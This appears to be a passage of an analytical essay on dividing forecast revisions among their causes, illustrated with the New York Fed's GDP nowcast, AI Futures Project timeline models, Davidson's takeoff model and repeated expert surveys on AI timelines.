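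The nowcast uses a dynamic factor model, which assumes that a few unobserved factors drive many economic statistics. *The New York Fed Staff Nowcast 2.0* (Almuzara, Baker and colleagues, 2023) describes the current version, which covers 35 data series, including GDP, employment, exports, house building and business surveys. The model uses its estimate of the factors to predict each coming statistic. The difference between the published figure and the prediction, which economists call the "news", changes the model's estimate of the factors and therefore of GDP.

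Bańbura and Modugno (2010), in *Maximum likelihood estimation of factor models on data sets with arbitrary pattern*, derived the relationship between the news and the revision, including for statistics that come out at the same time. Bańbura, Giannone and colleagues (2011), in *Nowcasting with daily data*, write it as

new forecast = old forecast + the sum of weight × (actual figure − predicted figure) over all releases

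The weight depends on how closely a statistic moves with GDP and how early it comes out. A model with only one variable is the easiest place to see where a weight comes from. Statsmodels' *Forecasting, updating datasets, and the "news"*, a guide to an open-source statistics library, predicts US inflation by assuming that about 67.5% of any departure from average inflation carries over into the next quarter. For the third quarter of 2008, the model predicted inflation 3.1 points above average, but the actual figure was 7.1 points below. This surprise of −10.2 points lowered the next quarter's forecast by 0.675 × 10.2, or 6.9 points. The weight is the share of a departure that carries over, which is 0.675 for the next quarter and 0.675 squared for the quarter after that.

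The New York Fed's GDP nowcast fell by 0.6 percentage points in the week to 7 July 2023, which the bank attributed to worse-than-expected data from manufacturing surveys and international trade. Its weekly reports show how much each statistic contributed to such changes. The *Nowcasting Report* (2019) for 24 May 2019 covers a short week, in which the nowcast for the second quarter fell from 1.79% to 1.41%. Predictions and actual figures in the table are percentage changes from the previous month.

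| Statistic | Predicted | Actual | Weight | Impact on nowcast (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New houses sold | −2.39 | −6.92 | 0.009 | −0.043 |
| New orders for durable goods | −0.49 | −2.11 | 0.019 | −0.031 |
| Shipments of durable goods | 0.36 | −1.56 | 0.117 | −0.226 |
| Manufacturers' unfilled orders | 0.32 | −0.06 | −0.020 | +0.008 |
| Inventories of durable goods | 0.30 | 0.44 | −0.219 | −0.030 |
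| Revisions to earlier data | | | | −0.057 |
| Total | | | | −0.379 |

Shipments account for about 60% of the fall. House sales came in further below their prediction, by 4.5 points against 1.9 for shipments, but their weight is less than a tenth as large. Inventories have a negative weight, so their larger-than-predicted rise lowered the growth estimate. An outsider can check every row with a calculator, to within rounding error.

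A small revision can also hide large effects that offset each other. In the week to 3 May 2019, the nowcast rose only from 2.08% to 2.15%. Nineteen new figures came out that week and, together with some revised ones, raised the estimate by a total of 0.48 percentage points and lowered it by 0.42. Consumer spending was much stronger than predicted, and an index of manufacturing was much weaker.

### Why the impacts add up

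The impacts sum to the revision because the formula is linear. Each surprise has a fixed weight, so a release's effect does not depend on the other surprises. Changing one thing at a time, removing one thing at a time and taking Shapley values would therefore all give the same shares, as long as "removing" a release means assuming that it matched the prediction.

The shares can still change if "removing" a release means supposing that nobody published it. Suppose two equally reliable surveys measure growth, each with as much random error as there is uncertainty about growth itself, and both come in 3 points above the prediction. If only one existed, the model would give it a weight of ½ and raise the nowcast by 1.5 points. If both come out at once, the model gives each a weight of ⅓ because their information overlaps, so each raises the nowcast by 1 point. If they come out a day apart, the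 first raises both the nowcast and the prediction for the second survey by 1.5 points. The second is then only 1.5 points above its prediction and adds half a point, for the same total of 2. Bańbura and colleagues point out that the news in a release depends on the order in which data come out.

The nowcast thus attributes more of the revision to the earlier of two overlapping releases. This is reasonable for describing what moved the estimate that week, but it would be a poor guide to which survey is worth paying for, since the later one would have moved the estimate just as much if it had come out first.

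### Revised data and re-estimated parameters

Statistical offices often correct figures they have already published, and these corrections can affect the nowcast as much as new figures do. In the last week of March 2019, according to the New York Fed's *Nowcasting Report* (2019) of 5 April, ten new figures were on balance weaker than expected and together lowered the first-quarter nowcast by 0.086 points. Revisions to old data raised it by 0.106 points, so the estimate went up.

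The weekly reports and Statsmodels both put all such corrections on one line, so a reader can see how much they mattered together but not how much each one contributed. *JDEMETRA+ Nowcasting*, by Charles, De Antonio Liedo and colleagues, describes software from the National Bank of Belgium that treats each corrected figure as a separate surprise and calculates its effect. The software shows the total on one line, which the user can expand to see the individual corrections. In a November 2014 update to a US growth forecast, the corrections with the largest effect were to September's industrial production and October's unemployment claims, though new figures mattered far more.

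Economists at the bank also re-estimate the model's parameters once a quarter, and the reports list the effect of this separately from the effect of news. In the first week of April 2019, re-estimation accounted for 0.004 points of a rise of about a third of a point in the second-quarter nowcast. The effect can be larger. Almuzara and colleagues reconstructed what their new model would have estimated in past years, and attributed 6% of the movement in its estimates in 2017–2019 to parameter revisions, and 19% in 2021–2022. Parameter revisions here include changes in which data the model treats as outliers. In the reconstruction for the third quarter of 2020, re-estimating the parameters in July cut the growth estimate from 51% to 27%.

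Once parameters change, the order matters again. Suppose a release is 3 points above the prediction, and re-estimation raises the release's weight from 0.1 to 0.2. The nowcast goes up by 0.6 points. If the modeller adds the release first, the news and the change in weight each contribute 0.3 points. If the modeller updates the weight first, the change in weight contributes nothing, because there is no surprise yet to multiply, and the news contributes all 0.6 points. The Shapley values are 0.45 for the news and 0.15 for the change in weight.

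For this reason the news method requires a fixed model. Charles and colleagues save the old model with its data, run the same model on the new data with the same parameters, and then calculate each contribution. They reject a common alternative, the "bridge equation", which regresses GDP directly on whichever monthly statistics are available. The equation changes as more statistics come out, so nobody can separate the effect of the new data on a revision from the effect of the new model.

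### Which of these conditions AI estimates meet

The nowcast depends on a steady supply of data. AI forecasters have less data, but the supply is growing as developers release new models every few months and METR and others measure them. A group that revises its forecast each quarter will usually have several new measurements to account for, and dividing a revision among those is easier than dividing it among the nineteen economic figures of a busy week. But the measurements overlap heavily, because one strong model will do well on many tests at once.

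The condition of a fixed model is harder to meet because AI forecasters are still working out which equations to use. The AI Futures Project, for example, rebuilt its model in the same update that shifted the model's output by four to five years. Forecasters can still borrow the Belgian procedure by running the new data through the old model before replacing it. This would give one subtotal for the new evidence and another for the change of model. Since the two may interact, forecasters should also try changing the model first, and publish both sets of subtotals if they differ greatly. A change in the definition of the milestone needs a third subtotal.

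AI forecasters could publish a prediction for every input, but they rarely do. Suppose a group predicts that the next leading model will have a time horizon of 40 hours, and writes down that each doubling above that figure would bring its median date forward by three months. If METR then measures 80 hours, the group moves its median forward by three months, whereas a measurement of 40 hours would leave it unchanged. Without the prediction, readers can't tell whether a high score surprised the forecaster or was already included in the old estimate.

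The weights are a bigger difficulty. The New York Fed's economists estimate theirs from data going back to 1985, which include about 150 quarters in which GDP was eventually known. There is no comparable record of Automated Coders arriving, and no AI catastrophe of the kind these forecasts concern has happened, so the three months per doubling in the example would come from judgement or from a model that rests on judgement. A publisher could still multiply that weight by a surprise and get a share that adds up with the others as exactly as in the nowcast, but would have no record of outcomes to show whether the weight was sensible.

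Even economists with such a record can forecast only a short way ahead, whereas forecasts of AI extend years ahead. Bańbura, Giannone and colleagues (2013), in *Now-casting and the real-time data flow*, report that statistical and institutional forecasts of GDP substantially outperform an assumption of constant growth only at very short horizons, chiefly for the current quarter.

An estimate can be wrong even when its revisions are divided exactly among their causes. The final nowcast for the first quarter of 2022 was growth of 4.1%, but the first official figure was a fall of 1.4%. The weights can also be wrong for a particular event. In September 2017 the nowcast dropped by 0.8 points, mainly because of weak industrial production. *NY Fed's GDP Nowcast plummeted to 1.3% for Q3 of 2017* (Sengezer, 2017) reports the bank's warning that Hurricane Harvey had caused part of the decline in manufacturing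 and that the model had probably exaggerated the decline's importance. The division correctly showed which statistic had moved the nowcast, but the bank had to explain separately that the statistic meant less than usual, and it did not correct the nowcast to reflect this. AI forecasters often do adjust their model output in this way, and they would need to list the adjustment as a separate cause.

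Forecasters can check a GDP nowcast against the official figure within months, but they may have to wait until 2040 to check a forecast of an AI catastrophe by that year. They can test part of their reasoning sooner by scoring their predictions of the inputs, such as time horizons. If a group's predicted time horizons are too low four times in a row, the group is underrating the pace of progress, and readers should expect its next prediction to be too low as well. Those scores would not test the weight the group uses to convert a longer time horizon into a higher chance of catastrophe.

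## Revisions produced by explicit quantitative models

The AI Futures Project has made its models public since April 2025 and revised its forecasts several times, so its record is a good test of how much of a revision an outsider can explain by rerunning a model.

### The corrections of 2025

The group released its first timelines model with *AI 2027*, and one version was simple enough to work through by hand. It began with the 80% time horizon, the length of task that AI completes four times out of five. At the time, this was about 15 minutes. Each forecaster guessed how long the horizon would have to be before AI counted as a superhuman coder. Eli Lifland guessed 10 years of human work, and a co-author, Nikola Jurkovic, guessed six weeks. The model calculated when the horizon would reach that length, then moved the date earlier to allow for AI speeding up AI research.

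The authors gave similar weight to two growth curves. On the first, the horizon doubled every 4.5 months. On the second, the first doubling took 4.5 months and each later one took 10% less time than the one before, so *n* doublings took

4.5 × (1 − 0.9^*n*) / 0.1 months

This total can never exceed 45 months, so the horizon becomes infinite in less than four years, however short it is to begin with.

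A computational physicist who blogs as titotal drew attention to this in a long critique of the model in June 2025. Another reader had run the code with a starting horizon of 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes, and the median date for a superhuman coder moved only to 2035. In such a model, new measurements of what AI can do will explain very little of any revision, because even an absurd measurement hardly affects the date. The forecasters' guesses about the horizon a superhuman coder needs also matter little. Lifland's required horizon was about 80 times as long as Jurkovic's, which adds 28 months to the wait on the first curve but only 8 on the second.

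The 10% figure mattered much more, but the authors gave it no uncertainty range and little justification. One of their arguments for accelerating growth was actually evidence against it. They had noted that AI companies were releasing models sooner after finishing them than they used to. But if older models waited longer for release, companies finished them earlier than the release dates suggest, so true progress was slower than it looked.

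Daniel Kokotajlo and Lifland dropped that argument and paid titotal a $500 bounty for finding the mistakes. They first replied that the critique was not strong enough to move their overall median significantly, then edited the reply to say that the resulting changes might. In July, Lifland's median for AGI moved from 2031 to 2033. The AI Futures Project later attributed this to corrections to the model and to "downlift", apparently METR's July finding that AI tools had slowed experienced programmers down. It did not say how much of the two-year shift came from each. Titotal's contribution is even harder to isolate, because Lifland had released a corrected model, with medians of 2029 and 2030, shortly before the critique appeared.

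The public code, *AI 2027 Timelines and Takeoff Simulations*, has the original model and the May 2025 version in separate folders, each with a parameter file. An outsider can run both versions with the same parameters to measure how those corrections changed the model output. But no file records how Lifland got from the model output to 2033.

### The five-year delay of December 2025

The group replaced this model in December 2025 with a much larger one. It has 33 parameters, according to METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), a research note by Thomas Kwa. The new model measures AI progress in "effective compute", which is the computing power used to train the best AI system multiplied by the efficiency of its software. It produces a date for the Automated Coder in three steps:

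1. It converts METR's trend from time horizons by date into time horizons by effective compute.
2. It extends this trend until the horizon reaches the length that the forecaster thinks an Automated Coder needs. The effective compute at that point is the amount required.
3. It simulates AI research to find when a leading company will have that much.

The third step contains a feedback loop. As effective compute grows, AI takes over a larger share of coding tasks. Human and AI coding labour combine with computing power for experiments and with "research taste", which is skill at choosing experiments and learning from them. Together these make up the research effort, *R*, which improves the efficiency of software, *S*:

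rate of change of *S* = *R* × *S*^(1 − β)

Better software raises effective compute, which lets AI automate more coding and so improve the software further. The parameter β sets how much harder each improvement is to find than the last. If β is zero, permanently doubling effort permanently doubles the growth rate of efficiency, but if β is above zero, the growth rate doubles at first and then falls back.

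With Lifland's median parameters, the old model put the arrival of the superhuman coder in January 2027, and the new one put it in December 2031. The announcement of the *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* divided this five-year difference among four groups of changes.

| Change | Delay | Kind of cause |
|---|---|---|
| New parameter values, mostly for the growth of time horizons | about 1 year | New data (0.6 years) and re-judged parameters |
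| A smaller effect of AI on AI research before the superhuman coder | about 2 years | Corrected errors and changed structure |
| Slower projected growth in computing power and staff | about 1 year | Re-judged inputs |
| Computing power for experiments added as an input to research | about 1 year | Changed structure |

The second row combines several faults in the old model. The model in effect set β to zero, which the authors had not realised. It also assumed that AI would help researchers far more on the way to the superhuman coder than the new model assumes. Half of that excess came from a bug and half from an optimistic method of interpolating between the present and the milestone.

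This explanation gives a size for each cause, and it supports the authors' ranking of modelling changes above new evidence. They tied only 0.6 years directly to new measurements, which showed that 80% time horizons had grown more slowly than their old parameters implied. Even if the first and third rows entirely reflected new evidence, evidence would account for two of the five years. The authors also noted that the 0.6 years left out a favourable result, the strong 50% time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5.

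The announcement does not give the order of the changes, and the order probably matters here. If research speed depends on labour alone, and AI doubles the supply of labour, research goes twice as fast. If speed depends equally on labour and on computing power for experiments, in proportion to the square root of each, the same doubling raises it by only 41%. Lowering the estimate of AI's contribution to labour will therefore delay the date more if the modeller does it before adding computing power for experiments to the model. The authors rounded the effect of each change to whole years, so a reader can't tell whether reversing the order would alter these figures by a month or by a year.

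The total also depends on which version of the old model serves as the baseline. The January 2027 date assumes that doublings of the time horizon get faster. With steady doublings, the old model gave September 2028, which would reduce the delay to explain to three and a quarter years. The authors chose the larger gap because the new model's median parameters also make doublings faster. That is a sensible reason, but quoting only "five years" leaves out the much smaller figure that the same models also support.

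Lifland's overall median for automated coding moved by only about two years. A second version of the old model put the superhuman coder in December 2028, but Lifland had set the overall median at 2030, partly to allow for unknown mistakes in the model. The forecast therefore already accounted for some of the mistakes that were later found. Discovering an error can change a model's output by years but the overall forecast by much less, and the five-year breakdown can't simply be scaled down to fit the smaller revision.

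### The reasons given in April 2026

The April 2026 revision moved both forecasters' medians for the Automated Coder about a year and a half earlier, from late 2029 for Kokotajlo and early 2032 for Lifland. Those starting points were already a few months earlier than the dates given in December, which were 2030 for Kokotajlo and mid-2032 for Lifland, because of either rounding or an unannounced change.

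The AI Futures Project listed four main reasons for the revision:

- It switched to a new version of METR's time horizon measure.
- It added results for three new AI systems, Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6.
- The forecasters shortened their estimates of the horizon's current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 for Kokotajlo and 4.5 for Lifland.
- Kokotajlo cut the 80% time horizon that an Automated Coder would need from 3 years to 1, because Opus 4.6 was impressive.

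The first two of these four causes act through the third, because the new measure and the new systems were among the stated reasons for shortening the doubling time. Kokotajlo made two important changes to the model's parameters and Lifland made one.

The forecasters wrote in summary that progress in AI coding had been faster than they expected over the last three to five months. That describes the new systems well, but METR's new measure also gave a faster trend than the old one, and the forecasters had re-analysed older results. Both changes would have shortened the doubling time even if no company had released anything since December. The announcement does not show how much of the reduction came from new AI systems and how much from measuring or analysing the old ones differently.

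*We need Git for AI Timelines* (2026), an essay proposing that forecasters log changes to their forecasts the way programmers log changes to code, objected most to the fourth reason. According to the essay, the cut from 3 years to 1 accounted for about half of Kokotajlo's 18-month revision, and its only justification was that Opus 4.6 had impressed him. The essay did not show how it calculated that share. It may have reasoned that going from 1 year to 3 takes 1.58 doublings, which at 5.5 months each is 8.7 months, or 48% of 18.

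A fuller calculation gives a smaller share. It uses the 80% horizon of 70 minutes that the essay reports for Opus 4.6, a human work year of 2,000 hours, and a constant doubling time. The table shows how many months the horizon would take to reach each requirement.

| Required horizon | Doubling every 5.5 months | Doubling every 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 68 | 49 |
| 1 year | 59 | 43 |

The two changes together bring the date forward by 25 months. Lowering the requirement brings it forward by 8.7 months if the forecaster makes that change first, and by 6.3 months if the forecaster shortens the doubling time first. Its Shapley value is the average of the two, 7.5 months, or 30% of the total. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, as in the old model's faster curve, the total falls to 13 months and the lower requirement accounts for only about 18% of it, because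 the lower requirement removes the last doublings, which are the quickest on this curve.

Neither calculation includes the feedback from AI research. In the full model, the required horizon also determines how quickly coding becomes automated, so lowering it could have a larger effect than calculated here. Running the April version of the public model four times, once for each cell of the table, would settle the question for the model's output. The announcement could have included those four dates with little extra work.

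Lifland's revision is a useful check on the criticism because he moved his date at least as far as Kokotajlo did without changing the required horizon. In December he had set that horizon at about 130 years, which is nearly 18 doublings from 70 minutes. On a steady trend, shortening each doubling by one month would bring his date forward by about 18 months. A large revision therefore did not require a judgement that Opus 4.6 was impressive, although Lifland's depended on a different guess, the 130-year horizon.

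A better objection to the fourth reason is that it may count Opus 4.6 twice. The system's measured time horizon had already helped shorten the doubling time. Its performance should lower the required horizon only if it was more useful than Kokotajlo would have expected from a system with that horizon. If he was impressed only that it could do longer tasks, the quantitative model already included that. It is unclear from the announcement which he meant.

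The authors also mentioned the rapid growth of Anthropic's revenue, events running at roughly 65% of the pace in *AI 2027*, and AI company researchers who expected automated research even sooner, whose opinions they said counted "for something". Because the authors did not quantify the effect of this evidence, readers cannot tell whether it moved the forecasts or only made the authors more comfortable with them.

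### New methods in the summer of 2026

The AI Futures Project's next update, in August, moved its dates only slightly earlier but changed much of the reasoning behind them. Because the required time horizon was so uncertain, the group added two other ways to estimate when an Automated Coder would arrive. The first extrapolates the leading AI company's revenue. The second, which the authors prefer, extrapolates "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up the work of software engineers at AI companies.

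A simple version of the uplift method assumes that uplift minus 1, the extra speed that AI provides, doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo estimated its three parameters as a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months and an uplift of 20 when the Automated Coder arrives. The extra speed must rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months. Counted from August 2026, this puts the Automated Coder's arrival in May 2028.

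A reader can calculate how changing any of these numbers would change the date. If the uplift required were 32, as the group's full model implies, the date would be three and a half months later. Requiring a time horizon of 130 years instead of one year adds 28 months if the horizon doubles every four months. Uncertainty about what counts as an Automated Coder therefore changes the date much less in the uplift method than in the time-horizon method.

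The estimate of current uplift is much weaker. Kokotajlo's rough lower bound was 1.04, from a METR study that found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2. METR thought its figures were too low because programmers who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Starting from 1.04 instead of 2 would delay the date by 23 months.

The doubling time also depends partly on other people's opinions. Uplift estimates from surveys of Anthropic's employees were 1.25 in September 2025 and 4 in April 2026, which implies a doubling time of about two months. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the first is a median among heavy users of the company's coding tool and the second is a geometric mean. The authors lengthened the doubling time to 3.5 months because the newer AI system, Claude Mythos Preview, was ahead of Anthropic's long-term trend. Kokotajlo then chose 5 months, partly out of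 deference to Lifland and to Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research. This last change adds about six months to the forecast.

The full model now combines the three methods, using weights that each forecaster chose. The authors were struck by how closely the methods agreed, and Kokotajlo became slightly more confident as a result. The authors admitted that they might have unconsciously picked parameters that confirmed their existing views. They had tried to set the parameters before looking at the results, but Lifland had already seen the output of the simple uplift model when he set his uplift parameters. The agreement is also weaker evidence because the same people guessed the inputs to all three methods.

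The update also corrected the code, which had assumed that AI research was currently progressing as fast as it would with no help from AI. That assumption was becoming less and less true and made the forecast dates too early, so correcting it should have pushed them later. The decision to stop allowing for government slowdowns, however, could only have made the dates earlier for any forecaster who had been allowing for them. The group didn't publish how much either change, or the new methods, moved the dates. As with the New York Fed's nowcast, a small net revision may hide larger effects that offset each other, though the Fed published the size of each effect.

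### Davidson's model with newer inputs

A revision should be easier to explain when a model's equations stay the same. In 2023 Tom Davidson, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, published a model of how long AI would take to go from being able to do 20% of cognitive tasks to being able to do all of them. His best guess was that this would require 10,000 times as much effective compute. The model put full automation of the economy around 2040. Its code, Epoch AI's *Full Takeoff Model*, is public and takes its parameters from a spreadsheet, so anyone can run it with new numbers.

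In early 2025, an analyst changed two inputs to Davidson's model. The first was the annual growth in effective compute, which the analyst raised from about 2.5-fold to about 12-fold based on newer estimates from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. The second was the effective compute needed for full automation, which the analyst lowered from 10^36 operations to 2 × 10^32. To get the lower figure, the analyst judged that the AI systems of late 2024 could automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks, and combined this with Davidson's estimate of the distance from there to full automation.

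| Inputs changed | Date of full automation |
|---|---|
| None | 2040 |
| Growth of effective compute | late 2034 |
| Effective compute required | 2032 |
| Both | late 2028 |

These four dates are enough to divide the whole change between the two causes. Faster growth alone brings the date forward by about 6 years and the lower requirement alone by about 8, but together they bring it forward by only about 12, because faster growth saves less time when the requirement is lower. The Shapley values are roughly 5 years for faster growth and 7 for the lower requirement.

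Only the first input is clearly data. The analyst admitted that the 2.5% was hard to ground in evidence and thought anything from 1% to 10% was plausible, so the larger share of the revision comes from a judgement about what existing systems could do. Keeping the equations fixed removed one source of confusion but did not guarantee that the new inputs were measurements.

The analyst's headline date was around 2030, rather than late 2028. It came from scenarios that allowed for slower growth in AI spending, which the analyst calculated in a separate spreadsheet because the public model was hard to adjust finely. The spreadsheet left out most of the original model's feedback between AI progress and investment or research, so the last step from 2028 to 2030 was partly due to a change of model. The *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* post likewise reports that Davidson's model gives medians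 in the late 2020s or early 2030s with newer data.

### Guesses inside and outside a model

Critics of the AI Futures Project have argued that these calculations explain less than they appear to. In the discussion of titotal's critique, one reader suspected that the forecasters had tuned technical details to fit their intuitions. The reader thought that if a model is very sensitive to small changes in its parameters, and the forecasters pick whatever values feel right, they might as well draw the graph by hand. Lifland replied that he had tried not to do this but had probably done it to some extent, and agreed that having so many free parameters was a reason to distrust the forecasts.

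Attribution can fail when a forecaster adjusts a model's inputs to fit a date they already believe. Suppose a forecaster sees an impressive product demonstration, comes to feel that automated coding is two years closer, and adjusts the required time horizon until the model gives the earlier date. Anyone who reruns the model will find that the new requirement caused the revision. The arithmetic will be correct, but the forecaster changed the requirement to match the date, and there will be no record of the demonstration that prompted the change.

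The modellers' best reply is that forecasters without a model make the same guesses but don't record them. Because Kokotajlo published the change from 3 years to 1, critics could dispute it and estimate its effect. Someone who was not impressed by Opus 4.6 can restore the 3 years and keep the rest of the revision. If Kokotajlo had only announced that recent progress had moved his median by 18 months, nobody could have separated the effect of the measured trend from the effect of his impression of Opus 4.6.

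There is also some evidence that the models influence their authors' views, and not only the reverse. In December 2025 the new model clashed with Kokotajlo's intuition that an Automated Coder was less than five years away. He decided that his intuition was probably wrong and mostly followed the model, which lengthened his timeline. If he had tuned the model to match his intuition, the two would not have clashed. His account of an earlier revision, in February 2025, is more ambiguous. He attributed his move from 2027 to 2028 mainly to an argument that Lifland and Jurkovic had developed, but added that the argument probably convinced him because "my intuitions have been shaped by events like the pretraining slowdown".

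Using fewer parameters makes the guesses easier to inspect. METR's simpler model has 8 parameters and omits time horizons and research taste. If AI can do a fraction *f* of research tasks, humans concentrate on the rest and the work speeds up by a factor of 1/(1 − *f*). Kwa assumed that *f* was between 25% and 50% in January 2026, which means a speed-up of 1.33 to 2. The model's median date for 99% automation of AI research is in 2032, and only two parameters change it much: how quickly software improvements get harder to find, and how much AI has to improve to automate more of the work. Kwa described the inputs as basically educated guesses, so having fewer of them does not make the forecast better supported.

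The number of parameters matters less for attribution than for understanding the model. A revision that changes two parameters needs four runs whether the model has 8 parameters or 33, because the other parameters stay fixed. But a simpler model can respond to less evidence, because evidence affects the result only if it bears on one of the model's inputs. A new time horizon from METR would not affect Kwa's date until someone decided what it implied about *f* or the speed of automation, and that decision would be another guess.

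The critics have a stronger case against adjustments that forecasters make after running the model. In December 2025 Kokotajlo added a year to the model's date for the Automated Coder. His considerations included caution about unknown errors, which favored a later date, and private information, which favored an earlier one. Readers know the net effect but not the size of either. By August his only adjustment was to move the model's date one month earlier, because events seemed to be moving at about 75% of the pace of *AI 2027*. His adjustment had changed by 13 months in eight months, and neither the April nor the August announcement explains when he dropped the extra year. If he dropped it in April, that could account for much of that month's 18-month revision, and readers could not tell from the four reasons listed.

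An adjustment made outside a model can still be explicit. In August Brendan Halstead, another of the forecasters, thought the model was overconfident in its 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. Halstead lowered these to 60% and 80%, and listed considerations that the model left out. Readers can see how much the adjustment changed the forecast, though not how much each consideration contributed. If the model's 2030 probability rises to 75% next quarter and Halstead's stays at 60%, readers will know that the adjustment has grown by five points and can ask why.

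Without such records, forecasters can forget why they changed an estimate. In the AI Futures Project's history of its forecasts, Lifland's median for AGI moved from 2038 to 2035 in mid-2024. Lifland had forgotten the reason, but thought the change came at least partly from spending time around people with shorter timelines.

Even a fully recorded change can rest on evidence that readers cannot see. In August, Lifland raised a parameter for how quickly AI's research taste improves, from 2.1 to 2.3, because of an evaluation by P-Zero Research that had not yet come out. Anyone can put 2.1 back into the model and see how the change affected the dates, but readers could not yet check whether the evaluation justified 2.3 rather than 2.2 or no change.

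## Revisions in expert panels and repeated surveys

Many published estimates of AI timelines and risk come from asking a group of people and combining their answers, with no model behind the number. The group's figure can change because its members changed their minds, because different people answered, or because the organisers reworded the question or combined the answers in a new way.

### Delphi and IDEA

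The best-known procedure for questioning experts is the Delphi method, which Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer developed at the RAND Corporation in the 1950s. Experts answer separately and don't learn who gave which answer. An organiser then sends them a summary of the answers and arguments and asks them to answer again, often for several rounds. In an early trial, seven experts estimated how many atomic bombs the Soviet Union would need to cut American munitions production by a given amount. Their first answers ranged from 50 to 5,000 and their last from 167 to 360. When answers converge like this, the arguments may have persuaded the experts, or the experts may just have felt uneasy about being far from everyone else.

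A newer procedure, the IDEA protocol, is named after its four steps: investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate. Each expert studies the question and privately gives a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value and a best guess. The experts then see one another's anonymous answers and discuss them with a facilitator, who tries to clear up misreadings of the question and bring out evidence that only some of them knew. They don't have to agree, and each privately gives a second estimate after the discussion. The organiser combines these second estimates, usually by taking a simple average.

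An organiser who wants to know why experts changed their estimates has to ask for reasons with the second estimate, because reasons recorded with the first explain only the original view. Sorting these reasons by kind is useful because an expert may revise an estimate after realising they had misread the question, without having learned anything about AI. The organiser can also ask for an extra estimate after showing the group's numbers and before sharing its arguments. If an expert goes from 10% to 14% after seeing the numbers and to 20% after hearing the arguments, four percentage points of the change came from the other experts' estimates and six from their arguments. Few panels do this, because every extra estimate takes up the experts' time.

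Aggregation, the last step, can change the published estimate even when no expert has changed their answer. Suppose five experts put a risk at 1%, 2%, 5%, 20% and 60%. The mean is 17.6% and the median is 5%, so an organiser who switches from one to the other will publish a very different figure from the same answers. The two also differ in how much they move when an expert revises an answer. If the middle expert goes from 5% to 10%, the median doubles, but the mean rises by only one percentage point.

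### Changed minds and changed membership

Suppose a panel of 100 people estimates the chance of an AI catastrophe. A year later, 60 of them answer again, and 40 new members replace the rest.

| Members | Number | First average | Second average | Contribution to the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stayed | 60 | 20% | 22% | 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 points |
| Left, then replaced | 40 | 10% | 30% | 0.4 × 20 = 8 points |
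| Whole panel | 100 | 16% | 25.2% | 9.2 points |

Changed minds account for only 1.2 of the 9.2 points, although a headline would report that experts' fears had risen by more than half. The two contributions add up exactly because the panel's average is a weighted sum of its members' answers. A change in a median can't be divided so simply. The post *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* tracks individual forecasters from 2023 to 2026 because a change in an aggregate may come entirely from a change in who is forecasting.

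The usual remedy is a matched panel, which includes only the people who answered the same question both times. In the example, the matched panel went from 20% to 22%. We can only guess whether the estimates of the 40 people who left would also have risen by two points. If they had, the original panel would now be at 18%, and the arrival of new members would account for the other 7.2 points. But people who lose interest in a survey about AI may well have different views on AI from those who keep answering.

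A panel's membership affects its average most when experts disagree widely, as they do on AI. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) split the variation in experts' forecasts into each expert's own uncertainty and the disagreement between experts, and found that disagreement accounted for 51%. When they asked in 2025 how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040, a quarter of the experts said 30% or less and another quarter said 81% or more. Replacing a few members of a small panel could easily change its average more than a year of news would.

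### The AI Impacts surveys

The longest-running series of such surveys comes from AI Impacts, a research project that asks machine-learning researchers when "high-level machine intelligence" will exist, meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The project tells respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption.

| Survey | Respondents | Even chance by | Years ahead |
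|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 45 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 37 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 24 |

The forecast date for human-level AI hardly moved between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, then moved twelve years earlier in the survey a year later. ChatGPT came out between the second and third surveys and may have caused the change. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, leaves open whether researchers were responding to progress or following an old habit of placing human-level AI 15 to 25 years away. The habit doesn't fit the earlier surveys well, because the answers in 2016 and 2022 were 45 and 37 years away. Neither explanation came from asking respondents what had changed their minds, and the question would not have applied to most of them because they had not taken part before.

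The 2023 survey also covered researchers from six publication venues, up from two. This matters partly because, in the 2016 survey, respondents from Asia expected high-level machine intelligence in about 30 years and North Americans in about 74. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the first report on that survey, describes a difference between its median and another survey's as tiny compared with this gap. A change in the mix of nationalities could therefore move the forecast date by years. Comparing only authors from the two original venues would remove one source of such changes, though not all.

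A matched panel can reveal changes that a comparison of different samples misses. In 2019, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues surveyed a new sample of researchers and recontacted all 352 respondents to a 2016 survey (*Forecasting AI Progress*, 2022). They could match 49 people's answers across the two surveys. The new sample gave an even chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2060, almost the same date as in the 2016 survey. Among the 49 people who answered both times, the date moved fourteen years later, from 2062 to 2076.

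The fourteen-year change could be due to chance, since it was not statistically significant in so small a group. The 49 who answered again were also not quite typical. Only 14% of them had taken their first degree in Asia, against 29% of those who didn't answer again, and in the new sample people with Asian degrees gave timelines about half as long as those of people with North American degrees. The new sample was also asked about an easier milestone, machines that outdo the typical paid worker at more than 90% of economically relevant tasks instead of at every task. That milestone should arrive sooner, so the unchanged date may mean that researchers had become a little more pessimistic about the pace of progress, as the matched panel suggests.

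The direction of the change between the two full samples depends on how the answers are combined. The published 2016 forecast for AI was 2061, which came from averaging the respondents' probabilities for each year. Zhang and colleagues instead fitted a curve to each person's answers and took the median of the curves' parameters, which gave 2060 for their own survey and 2058 for the 2016 answers. The forecast therefore moved one year earlier if the published dates are compared, but two years later if the same method is used for both surveys. Zhang and colleagues reported the recalculated figure, as any publisher should after changing how it combines answers.

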